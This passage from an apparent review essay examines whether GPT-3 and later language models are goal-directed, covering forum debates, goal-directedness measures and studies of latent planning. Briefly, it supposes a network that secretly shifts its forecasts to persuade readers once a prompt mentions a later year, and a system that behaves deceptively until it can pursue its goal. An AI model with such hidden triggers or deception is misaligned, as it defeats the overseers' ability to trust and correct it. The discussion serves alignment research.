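Wrong answers are even less informative about whether a system is trying. If a student who can't do a sum and one who can but isn't trying are both almost certain to get it wrong, a wrong answer doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. GPT-3 might also have given a wrong answer because it was predicting a writer who would get the sum wrong, or because the sampling program drew an unlikely token.

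Changing the prompt can at least reveal ability that an earlier prompt missed. *How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3* describes a large improvement from asking the model to show its work. In *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, which covers a later model, setting the temperature to zero raised accuracy on a set of additions from 70% to 93.5%, and also telling the model to use its best technique raised it to 97.5%. But a better result with a different prompt does not show that the model had been holding back.

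### How much of its ability a model uses

Researchers later found a way to measure ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They argued that earlier work on AI had often confused this with performing well. Their measure is

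GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

R_actual is the model's average score on a task, R_random is the average score from choosing actions at random, and R_capable is the score the model should get if it made full use of its abilities. A GD of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and a GD of 0 means it did no better than chance. A GD above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

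The tasks involved simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest one, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the three, four or five blocks available. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The method had three steps:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record how large its errors are.
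2. Simulate a model that makes errors of that size but always chooses the two blocks that seem tallest. Its average tower gives R_capable.
3. Give the real model the whole task, and compare its towers with the simulated ones.

Suppose that random pairs of blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, and the real ones average 16.2 cm. Then GD = 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A clumsier model whose measuring errors limited it to 16.2 cm would get a GD of 1 for the same towers, like a beginner at chess who plays as well as they can.

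In other tasks, models had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, Everitt and colleagues replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted a Wikipedia passage as a distraction. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and the models' ranking was roughly the same across tasks. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when it also had to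 choose the arrangement.

The researchers tested whether longer conversations explained the shortfall on the full task by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the main explanation. The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer did not matter. It built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, but even its encouraged performance fell well short of what its measuring skill allowed.

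The method still relies on the models trying hard at the small tasks. If a model also makes little effort when it measures a single block, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its GD will be too high. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption and note that a model must also understand how the small tasks combine. Low scores may have causes other than a lack of effort. For instance, developers often train models to be brief, which could conflict with measuring a block twenty times.

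### Mistakes and mistaken beliefs

A model can also act badly because it has misread its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The model had to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid. It saw the whole grid as text, so it did not have to explore or remember anything. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and ranged from completely open spaces to mazes.

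The model chose the best available move less often on harder grids. On one set of test grids, the share of such moves was 97.3% at the smallest size and 78.7% at the largest. In the mazes, it was 66.6%. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence of adaptation in the review's sense, although a rotated grid is a fairly mild change.

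Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A system aiming only to reach the goal square would have ignored the key, whereas a text predictor might well predict that a character in a game would pick it up.

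To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square from the model's internal state. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the goal and the model's position close to the right squares, but not exactly on them. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes would have been sensible on the map that the probe recovered. The researchers concluded that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

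The test is useful, but the figure probably overstates how many mistakes an inaccurate map explains. There are only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some mistakes will fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than they fitted the recovered map. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the goal and the model, the recovered maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as sensible.

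Arghal and colleagues used another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal state. Before the model began its written reasoning, the probe got the next move right 41.5% of the time, and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% and about 0.1%. So the internal state contained some information about later moves, but the probe rarely recovered a long plan. In preliminary experiments, changing the internal state at a single layer did not alter the model's behaviour, and Arghal and colleagues say they have not established that these representations cause its moves.

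### Goals supplied by the prompt

Both studies gave the model its goal in the prompt, so they measure how well a model pursues a goal someone else set. Everitt and colleagues state that they did not test for goals a model has of its own or acquired in training. They cite work from 2023 which found that language models in conversation did not try to accomplish anything on their own or steer towards a result over several turns.

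Neither study tested the original GPT-3, and applying the GD formula to it could be misleading. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with the passage alone and 86.4% with completed examples. If the higher figure measures its ability and random guessing scores roughly zero, GPT-3's GD with the passage alone is 76.2 / 86.4, or about 0.88. That would suggest it left some of its ability unused, but the shortfall may reflect how unclear the task was without the examples.

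Choosing accurate forecasting as the goal avoids that problem but creates another. The formula requires a separate estimate of how well GPT-3 could forecast if it fully used its abilities, and forecasting has no obvious subtask that would provide one. If the forecasts themselves are the only evidence of its ability, R_actual and R_capable are equal, and GPT-3 gets a perfect score for any forecasts that beat chance.

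## Behaviour, internal workings and the purpose of a definition

Ngo thought that definitions based on behaviour could not account for cases like the beginner at chess, who tries to win but doesn't make the best moves. In his 2020 report he argued for a cognitive definition, based on how a system reaches its decisions. He also thought that Dennett's method only worked for an observer who already knew which goals a system was likely to have, as people do with other people but not with a neural network with a trillion parameters.

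The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and his colleagues had already proposed a cognitive definition. They called a system an optimizer if it explicitly represents an objective and searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on it. Ngo found this promising but wasn't sure what "explicitly represents" meant, since it is unclear whether a human brain explicitly represents anything. The definition also didn't distinguish planners such as humans from gradient descent, the training procedure that improves a network through many small adjustments.

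### Ngo's six traits

Ngo instead listed six abilities that he expected a goal-directed system to have:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes.
- Scale: its choice is sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
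- Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Each trait is a matter of degree, and Ngo did not claim the list was complete. He thought a calculator probably had none of them. A satellite navigation program is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congestion.

Shimi commented that the first three traits looked like a restatement of Hubinger's optimizer, because a system that ranks plans by their outcomes still needs a criterion for ranking them. Ngo replied that his version required the system to represent the values of its choices instead of an objective function, but admitted he did not know how much of an improvement this was.

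Ngo did not assess GPT-3 against the six traits. His most relevant remark was about self-awareness. He suggested that a future system trained on abstract, third-person data might develop a very sophisticated model of the world that left out the system itself, and that a "sufficiently advanced language or physics model" might be an example. Applying the six traits to GPT-3 therefore means working from what OpenAI published about its design and training.

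All of GPT-3's training text was older than GPT-3, so none of it described GPT-3. Its predictions could not affect that text, so modelling its own influence would not have made them more accurate. A character in text GPT-3 generated could say "I am a language model", but that is no better evidence of self-awareness than Dale saying he sells cars.

Planning is harder to assess. GPT-3 runs through its 96 layers once for each token, and nothing in its design lists possible continuations and compares them. Even two options for each of the next 20 words would give about a million continuations. But the network may have learned to look ahead without considering them one at a time. GPT-3 could also plan in the text itself. If it writes that Dale will mention the warranty first and cut the price only if that fails, the plan becomes part of the prompt and can influence everything he says afterwards.

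The sampling program is clearly not consequentialist, since it draws each token at random without evaluating how the text will continue. The network might conceivably compare outcomes internally, but its training gave no particular reason to expect either this or sensitivity to distant effects, which Ngo called "scale".

Shimi asked whether coherence meant keeping one goal forever. Ngo answered that a system had to keep a goal for more than a few minutes, and that the whole system had to work towards it. Dale can meet this standard for the length of a story. The network predicts the couple's lines as well as Dale's, so it doesn't work as a whole towards selling the car. Training adjusted all the network's parameters to reduce the same loss, which gave it a unified design but does not show that it had a plan.

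Dale can also be flexible, changing tactics when the couple object. The loop is less flexible in one respect, because it never deletes a token. GPT-3 therefore couldn't rewrite a paragraph the way a novelist can, and could only continue from it.

Dale therefore has more of the six traits than the network appears to have. The network probably had little self-awareness. Nobody had managed to interpret the computations that determined whether it planned or compared outcomes.

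### Mark Xu's two kinds of goal-directedness

While doing research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with Hubinger as his mentor, Mark Xu worked out what it would mean to look for a goal in a system's mechanism. His *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) begins with an analogy from computer science.

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a limited number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next symbol determine a single new state. In a nondeterministic automaton, they may allow several new states, and the automaton accepts the string if any possible route ends in an accepting state.

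Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings, but the equivalent usually needs many more states. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states to recognize the strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1, while a deterministic one needs 1,024.

An observer who sees only which strings a machine accepts can't tell whether it is deterministic or nondeterministic. Xu therefore used "nondeterministic" in two senses. A machine is behaviourally nondeterministic if its behaviour is simpler to describe as nondeterministic, and mechanistically nondeterministic if its internal transitions are nondeterministic. A deterministic machine built to emulate the 11-state automaton is behaviourally nondeterministic but mechanistically deterministic. Shimi objected that no real mechanism could be nondeterministic in this sense, because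 a machine's next step is either fixed or random. His objection complicates the analogy, but a system's simplest description can still differ from how it works.

Xu applied the same distinction to goals. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if goals help to predict its actions, and mechanistically goal-directed if they help to predict its internal structure. Roughly, one should be able to divide a mechanistically goal-directed system into a goal and an optimization process that pursues it. The part that represents the goal should be fairly compact, and the process should be able to achieve the goal in many environments.

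Xu left out the 2021 review's test of far-sightedness. He thought far-sighted systems were more dangerous but no more goal-directed, because their mechanism might differ only in a single number, the discount factor. A system multiplies the value of a reward by this factor for each step it has to wait. With a factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value, but with 0.99 it counts for about 90%.

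The two kinds of goal-directedness might usually occur together. Xu's main conjecture was that a behaviourally goal-directed system will also be mechanistically goal-directed, given assumptions such as sufficiently complicated goals and sufficiently varied environments. He divided this into narrower conjectures:

- A system that tends to achieve its goal contains explicit optimization. If it is efficient, it applies a lot of optimization, and if it is reliable, its optimization mechanism is robust.
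- A system that appears to have one of a fairly narrow range of likely goals represents that goal explicitly. If the goal generalizes in a desirable way, the system represents it in high-level concepts, and if the goal is large in scale and long-term, it is simple.

Xu offered these as open questions. A large collection of rules of thumb might achieve complicated goals in varied environments without explicit search, and he asked how much "cached optimization" such rules could contain.

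GPT-3 is a difficult case for the conjectures, though Xu did not discuss it. Dale behaves as if he wants to sell the car, so the main conjecture implies that some part of the system that writes him represents his goal and searches for ways to achieve it. Andreas's experiments suggest that language models represent some of what a speaker believes and wants. But a network trained on a lot of sales talk might produce Dale's next line from familiar patterns, without searching for anything.

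The conjectures also support inferences about mechanism only from goal-directed behaviour. Even if they were all true, the lack of an obvious goal in GPT-3's forecasts would not show that the network contained no goal.

### Shimi's case for behaviour

Xu gave the example of a maze-solving program that might use good rules of thumb or might search the maze systematically. Shimi answered that two such programs would behave identically only in the mazes they had been trained or tested on. He thought the difference in mechanism would be irrelevant if they behaved identically in every situation.

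Shimi had defended this view in a 2020 post in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, a series that he and his collaborators described as not fully polished. He argued that goal-directedness is a property of a system's complete behaviour, meaning what it would do in every possible environment. Two systems with the same complete behaviour would therefore be equally goal-directed, even if one were a huge lookup table. Researchers might need to study a system's structure to work out how goal-directed it is, but the structure is not part of the definition.

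He argued that people wanted to know about goal-directedness to predict whether an AI would be safe and competitive. Both depend only on what the AI does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two equally safe and competitive systems could differ in how goal-directed they were, and goal-directedness would no longer be a good predictor.

Ngo replied with an analogy to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, since one may be tired and go to bed. A purely behavioural definition would also have trouble with people who pretend to be angry, or who fantasize about punching someone and never do it. Another commenter added that goals are supposed to cause behaviour, and that a cause need not consist of the behaviour it explains.

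Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed but kept his conclusion. He wrote that if someone pretending to be angry would act exactly like an angry person in every situation, the difference would not matter for predicting whether they would punch him.

Ngo thought this case was too unlike anything people would meet to affect how they use the concept. He doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically but thought very differently, except with an infinite lookup table. The table in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* is practical because the nine squares of a noughts-and-crosses board have at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements. But a table of replies to every 20-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words would need 10⁶⁰ entries, which supports Ngo's doubt.

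Ngo used AlphaGo to illustrate why mechanism matters in practice. The full program searches through many possible games before it moves. One of its networks plays very well on its own without searching. Someone watching ordinary games would struggle to tell the two apart, but knowing which one searches helps predict how they will play in positions no one has seen.

### Shimi's revision and GPT-3

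Shimi called his earlier posts on the subject confused in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, published in August 2021. He denied being a behaviourist, and pointed out that Dennett's approach, which he favoured, assigns beliefs and desires to systems. He also now saw more value in asking what a system could justifiably believe, given its training data and learning algorithm. But he still thought that a definition should identify a range of behaviours, and that even a structural definition would be interesting because of the behaviour it implied. His main doubt was whether anyone could describe the range of behaviours precisely.

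A commenter asked about deception, since a system with a goal could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of. Shimi replied that such a system would eventually have to act in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal. This is a reasonable defence of his definition, because a system's complete behaviour includes what it does later. But it doesn't help someone decide whether to trust the system now, and Shimi said he was not yet sure researchers could detect deception.

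By this point, Shimi and Ngo largely agreed about what researchers should examine. Both thought researchers would have to look inside a system, but Shimi regarded its internal workings as evidence about its behaviour, while Ngo considered them part of what goal-directedness is.

Researchers could hardly study GPT-3's internal workings in 2021. OpenAI had not released the model's parameters, so most researchers could see only its text and some of its probabilities. Even with the parameters, they would have had few ways to interpret them. According to the 2021 review, OpenAI's work on the inner workings of neural networks might eventually help to identify a system's concepts, but the problem was far from solved.

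Nobody therefore had the evidence needed to apply a cognitive definition. This made behavioural tests attractive, although Shimi's definition also required more than anyone could observe. Even a million samples of GPT-3's text would be a tiny part of its complete behaviour, and a reader would need some idea of how the network worked to know whether the rest was similar. Researchers now have better tools for newer models, and Arghal and colleagues recovered some information about a model's goal and next moves from its internal state.

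### What the definition was for

Shimi, Campolo and Collman based their five tests on intuitions, following Kosoy's suggestion that intuitions play roughly the same role in philosophy as experimental data do in science. On this view, a definition should agree with intuitions in simple cases, and anyone who rejects an intuition needs good reasons.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another forum researcher, preferred to start from the standard arguments for AI catastrophe and look for a definition that made them work. If none existed, he thought, that would be good news, because the arguments would be wrong. Shah similarly would choose the definition that made the risk argument work best, though he accepted that the five tests might be useful in the search for definitions.

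Kokotajlo also suggested starting from the standard example of a goal-directed system, which represents a way the world could be, considers various plans for bringing it about, and acts on the one that seems most effective. Other systems are goal-directed if they resemble it in the relevant ways. He liked this approach because people then have to ask what they want the concept for, since that determines which resemblances are relevant.

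Shimi replied that proving that no definition could support the arguments looked extremely hard. He was betting that if the arguments failed for a definition close to most people's intuitions, they would probably fail for other definitions too. Kokotajlo thought it would be stronger evidence if people tried hard, and failed, to find a definition that supported the arguments.

Shimi then wrote a post against what he called the backward approach, which starts from the arguments about risk and asks what property they rely on. He had tried it on the researcher Steve Omohundro's arguments that AI systems will want to improve themselves and become more rational. As far as he could tell, each argument relied only on the assumption that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goals. That was the idea he was trying to make precise, so he had to return to intuitions. He proposed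 to find a definition, check it against intuitions, and only then apply it to the arguments about risk.

In the comments, Kokotajlo worried that checking definitions against intuitions might eliminate one that worked well for the risk arguments. He thought intuitions should guide the search for a definition but shouldn't be enough to rule one out. Shimi agreed and said he would accept a definition that went against some intuitions.

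Ngo doubted that the two approaches were distinct. He argued that intuitions about people would miss important possibilities, and that intuitions about superintelligent machines already came from thinking about risk. He did not expect to find a formal definition of agency, any more than one of tables or democracy. He thought it was better to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and ask which ones were useful to include. He planned to identify traits that made an AI much more dangerous but contributed little to its abilities, then design training that prevented them. Shimi gave up the distinction between forward and backward approaches, though he still preferred to find a core concept first and then adapt it to AI safety.

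In his comments on the 2021 review, Ngo gave three reasons why a definition should also cover how training produces goal-directedness. First, nobody had an artificial general intelligence to observe, so people could predict whether one would be goal-directed only from how it might arise. Second, a deceptive system's past behaviour could be misleading. Third, if someone built a dangerous system, they would need to know which part of the training was responsible in order to change it. Shimi thought researchers needed a definition before they could study how training produced the trait. Ngo answered that they would have to do both together, adjusting the definition as they found new examples.

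These purposes lead to different questions about GPT-3. Suppose researchers had found that the network compared several possible endings of a sentence before predicting the next word. Most people would intuitively consider GPT-3 somewhat more goal-directed, because this resembles planning. Kokotajlo and Shah would have asked whether comparing endings gave GPT-3 any reason to seek power or avoid being switched off, which it does not. Ngo would have asked which features of the training had produced the comparison, and whether the same training would lead a larger model to plan further ahead.

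The form of the answer changes too. Shimi's tests produce a profile and don't require an overall verdict, so GPT-3 could do well on adapting to new prompts and badly on far-sightedness. The argument for catastrophe requires something closer to a yes or no. Ngo was interested in GPT-3 mainly as an example of what a training method produces, and he expected agency to require selection during training.

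### Whether anyone can measure it objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, published in August 2025, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, though many attempts to measure it rely on the assumption that it can be. They think a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

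Rajcic and Søgaard begin with variations on the mouse and cheese example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every route is equally good. The measure gives zero when a system can't affect the outcome. They note that zero is also the highest possible score in that case, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.

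This is correct, but the problem is more with the experiment than with objectivity. A grid without cheese can't show whether a mouse wants cheese, but the researcher can use another grid. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that this class of problems could easily be addressed.

They make a stronger objection about how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. More generally, an observer has to distinguish a goal described by the conditions p₁ to pₙ from one with an extra condition pₙ₊₁, and can always think of another condition to add.

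Experiments can rule out many of these alternatives. To test whether Dale wants to sell this hatchback or just needs any sale by the end of the month, someone could add a sentence in which the couple ask about a van. No finite set of tests will exclude every alternative, but the same is true of most scientific claims, and people still find some of them objectively better supported than others. The problem is more serious for the network, because "predict the next token" and "predict the next token in the kind of text found in the training data" fit its behaviour equally well on ordinary prompts, and on strange ones it may be unclear what would count as a correct prediction.

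Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move may now depend on what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness is intractable to model once mutual influence is taken into account. That is a good reason to distrust scores that treat an agent as if it were alone. But a quantity can have a definite value even if nobody can calculate it, as with the length of the shortest program that produces a given text.

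Their main objection to methods that look inside a system is that different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They tested this by training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks were to separate two clusters of points, but the clusters' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to identify which task a network had learned from its raw weights, and neither kind did better than chance. They concluded that goals are not directly encoded in a network, and that for most problems, most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

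The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because networks with more than one layer can compute the same thing with very different weights. A tiny linear network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 outputs six times the input, and so does one with weights of −2 and −3. A classifier given only the separate weights may find nothing in common between the two networks, even though each pair of weights multiplies to 6. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their classifiers' limitations might explain the failure.

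Running the networks would also be an easy way to tell them apart. A network trained on one task should separate that task's clusters well and usually do worse on the other's, unless the same boundary works for both. These networks were simple classifiers, and the "goal" in the experiment was the task someone had trained them to do. Ngo would have called it a design objective, so the result provides little evidence about whether a system's own goals can be found inside it.

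Their case is strongest where a score depends on the observer's choices. For example, Orseau and colleagues chose which goals to allow for their triangle, and Kosoy's definition requires a prior, but nothing about GPT-3 determines which prior is right.

But a measurement can depend on a framework and still be objective within it. A train passenger is moving relative to the track but not relative to the seat, and both statements are objective. Once researchers have fixed the possible goals, the prior and the range of situations, the score doesn't depend on who calculates it. Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that physicists can convert one speed into the other exactly, while nobody has a similar rule for measures of goal-directedness. So a statement such as "GPT-3 is 30% goal-directed" would mean little without the framework that produced the number.

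Rajcic and Søgaard accept much of this in practice. They are open to using the existing measures as tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to put AI agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without first assuming that the agents have goals. They admit that people may later use the agents in ways the simulations did not cover. Researchers would also still have to decide which kinds of persistence count, because the term could describe both Dale's repeated attempts to sell the car and a broken copy of GPT-3 that writes only commas.

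They draw part of their inspiration from biology, citing a finding that mice represent their progress through a task and need not represent the goal itself. But biologists' talk of goals does not always raise the same issue. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts for such talk. One is an old debate about why living things in general seem directed towards ends, and another is about whether particular animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour.

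*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more optimistic about looking for real goals. It proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores information about the goal and keeps it stable. A similar test of GPT-3 would alter the network's internal state partway through a story so that Dale no longer wanted to sell, then see whether the wish came back. If it did, researchers would still have to check whether the network was only continuing Dale's earlier lines, which would remain in the transcript.

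## Does training only to predict text leave a system without goals?

Some forum users thought that the way OpenAI had trained GPT-3 settled the question without any of these tests. "It's not an agent. It's a predictor," one of them wrote about GPT, adding that it did not want to make paperclips. Writers usually gave only part of the reasoning behind this view. Written out in full, it has four steps:

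1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text.
2. A system trained only to predict has no goals about the world.
3. The disasters that safety researchers fear come from systems with such goals.
4. Therefore GPT-3, and larger versions of it, are safe.

Step 1 was true of GPT-3 in 2020, and step 3 leaves out harms that don't require goals, such as misuse. Most of the forum dispute was about step 2. Under step 2, a predictor might aim at accurate forecasts, but it doesn't prefer some states of the world to others, unlike Dale, who wants the couple to drive home in the hatchback.

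### Why prediction might not produce goals

The commenter who compared GPT-3 to a graphing calculator in the summer of 2020 described it as good at producing text that nobody would have been surprised to find on the internet. A larger network trained on more text would, in the commenter's view, produce even less surprising text. The main dangers were that people would misuse such a system or build something more dangerous out of it. The commenter saw no obvious reason why better prediction would bring a system closer to having goals, just as multiplying larger numbers does not bring a calculator closer to wanting to multiply.

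Other papers also distinguished predicting from wanting. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) contrasts GPT-3, which predicts the next word whatever the task, with people, who use words to express goals and desires. *Building AGI Using Language Models* says more bluntly that neither GPT-3 nor any future "GPT-x" can follow goals or maximize utility. That may be a fair description of the design, but a claim about every future version needs a reason to think goals won't appear as prediction improves.

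In his 2020 report, Ngo argued that agency is a set of abilities that a system develops only if its training selects for them. He compared language models to the human visual system, which is very useful but not very goal-directed in its own right. He could imagine language models improving until they answered questions that no human could, while still having none of his six traits of agency.

Ngo also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. He reasoned that scientific research might therefore be easier to automate than goals and desires, which are more deeply ingrained in human thought. He suggested that people see understanding the world and changing it as closely linked because evolution selected their ancestors for acting on what they understood.

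GPT-3's training fits this argument well. A forum user who worked on language models pointed out that the training involves no sampling of text from the model. Training therefore could not favour a network for influencing people with its words.

The comparison with vision is weaker in one respect, because GPT-3 was trained to predict what people write, and people's wishes explain much of it. A visual system can recognize a cup without representing anyone's wishes. GPT-3's training therefore favored learning how goals work, even if it did not favor having goals of its own.

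The post *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer* suggested that an AI could consult a simulated human before acting, for instance by asking whether Jean-Luc Picard, the starship captain in *Star Trek*, would approve of turning everything into paperclips. A commenter replied that the main difficulty had always been getting an AI to care about what people want, rather than getting it to model what they want. The usual phrase is "The Genie knows, but doesn't care." This is normally a warning, but it also lends some support to step 2. If knowing what people want does not make a system want the same things, it does not obviously make the system want anything else either.

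Ngo did not think the selection argument settled the question for AI in general. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue goals in an open-ended environment, and training an AI in a rich simulated world would reward it for thinking strategically over long periods. He also expected economic pressure towards systems with goals, because a question-answering system that aimed to help its users understand the world might be much more useful than one that was merely accurate. His argument therefore supports step 2 only for training that does not select for agency.

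### Systems built to model the world

In the post *GPT-X, Paperclip Maximizer?*, the forum user meanderingmoose questions whether anyone could give a generally intelligent system a final goal, and compares two ways of building such a system.

One way to train a system is to start with a final goal, such as making paperclips, and adjust the system to serve that goal better. This works for AlphaGo because nearly everything on a Go board affects who wins. But most things in the natural world have almost nothing to do with paperclips, so a system that learned only from its success at making them would get little help in forming the concept of a dog. The post therefore considers this an unlikely route to general intelligence.

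The other way is to build a system that learns a model of its surroundings and then uses it to solve problems. The post's main example is the human neocortex, which it describes as the part of the brain that models the world. A baby learns about objects and language without a particular task to guide it. The post's example from AI is GPT-3, which learned only to predict text but could write stories, compose poems and attempt sums.

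According to the post, such systems can have goals but not final ones. Older parts of the brain put "pressure" on the neocortex to seek food, drink and sex, and people usually act on it but can choose not to. Developers might have to control systems like GPT-3 in a similarly inexact way. Suppose they want GPT-3 always to portray humans favourably. They can't specify this before training, when the network has no concept of a human, or afterwards, because nobody knows which of its parameters to change. They could filter out certain negative words near "human", but some unflattering portrayals would still get through.

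The author had low confidence in the argument and suspected that something important was missing. One gap is that GPT-3, like the imagined paperclip maker, learned by repeated adjustment towards a single, exactly specified score. The difference was that GPT-3's score measured text predictions instead of paperclips. The post gives a good reason why predicting text should teach a system more concepts than counting paperclips would, but this doesn't settle whether a system with those concepts would also have goals.

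The comparison with the brain is not very reassuring either. If the post is right about the neocortex, people are built around a model of the world, with pressures added, and they have many goals about the world. The comparison suggests that a predictor might have no goals until someone adds the pressures, but it gives no reason to expect the goals to stay weak afterwards.

### What the training data leaves open

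One commenter replied to the calculator comparison that nobody knew how GPT-3 worked inside, but this was only a reason not to rule goals out. The commenter then made the stronger argument that infinitely many models of the world predict any given set of data equally well but can make different predictions about what comes next.

Two networks could give identical forecasts for every text in the training data but differ on other text. One might have learned only how texts tend to continue. The other might have learned this too, but shift its forecasts towards text that would persuade readers to buy cars whenever a prompt mentions a year later than any in its training data. Both would have the same training loss, so researchers could not tell them apart by their loss.

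The selection argument is a partial answer, because two networks with the same loss may not be equally likely to result from training. Training changes a parameter only if the change would affect the loss, so it would not have pushed the second network toward a preference for car sales that made no difference to any forecast. Such a preference would have to arise by chance, which is unlikely for anything complicated, or as a side effect of something that did improve the forecasts. The more serious possibility is therefore that some of the mechanisms for making good predictions could also serve a goal.

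The commenter's own fear was about the "implicit prior", meaning whatever makes training arrive at one model of the world when many would fit the data. The commenter expected disaster if it resembled the universal prior, which is another name for the Solomonoff prior in Kosoy's definition. Some theorists have argued that some of the short programs favoured by that prior contain intelligent beings, who might forecast accurately until a false forecast would benefit them.

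The commenter admitted that GPT-3's implicit prior probably wasn't the universal prior, and suggested only that similar worries might apply. The theoretical argument doesn't easily apply to GPT-3, because it concerns programs with no limit on their running time, while GPT-3 did a fixed amount of computation for each token, far too little to simulate a civilization.

### Planning in order to predict

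Planning is the most obvious candidate for a mechanism that could help a system both predict text and pursue a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the source of Hubinger's definition of an optimizer, raised the concern that a trained network might fit that definition. Such a network could do well in training even if its internal objective differed from the training objective. For GPT-3, the worry was that a search process might develop because it improved predictions, and then operate where nobody expected it to.

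Later in 2020, a forum writer described how this might begin. Suppose a poem about cheeses has reached a point where "orange" seems the most likely next word. Few words rhyme with "orange", so a poet who looked ahead might choose "marigold" instead. A network that internally tried out several continuations would find more good ones after "marigold" and raise that word's probability. If the poet wrote "marigold", training would strengthen whatever computation had raised its probability. A chess puzzle in the training data could have a similar effect, since predicting the solution may require working out how black can win against white's best replies.

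One reader compared predicting text to predicting the weather, where even an excellent forecaster's accuracy falls quickly with each further step. People write the rest of a text because readers couldn't have guessed it from the beginning, so a network would gain little by guessing far ahead. Another reader argued that looking ahead cannot improve the predictions of a network that already gives the next token its correct probability. The writer answered that this is true only of a perfect predictor, and that the original argument was about networks that were still imperfect. The answer is sound, but it does not show that looking ahead is the easiest way for an imperfect network to improve.

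Several readers expected GPT-3 to rely on simpler methods. It might learn which words are easy to rhyme, or recognize that a sentence is turning into a question, without comparing possible endings. The writer agreed that such rules would be less worrying because they would be harder to reuse for planning in other areas. A reader suggested the choice between "a" and "an" as a simple test, because it depends on a word the network has not yet produced. Another reader tried this test on GPT-3 and concluded that it probably did look ahead, although correct articles alone don't show how a network produced them.

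Researchers have since examined this choice inside newer models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off its internal features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening those features in models that had failed made "an" more likely.

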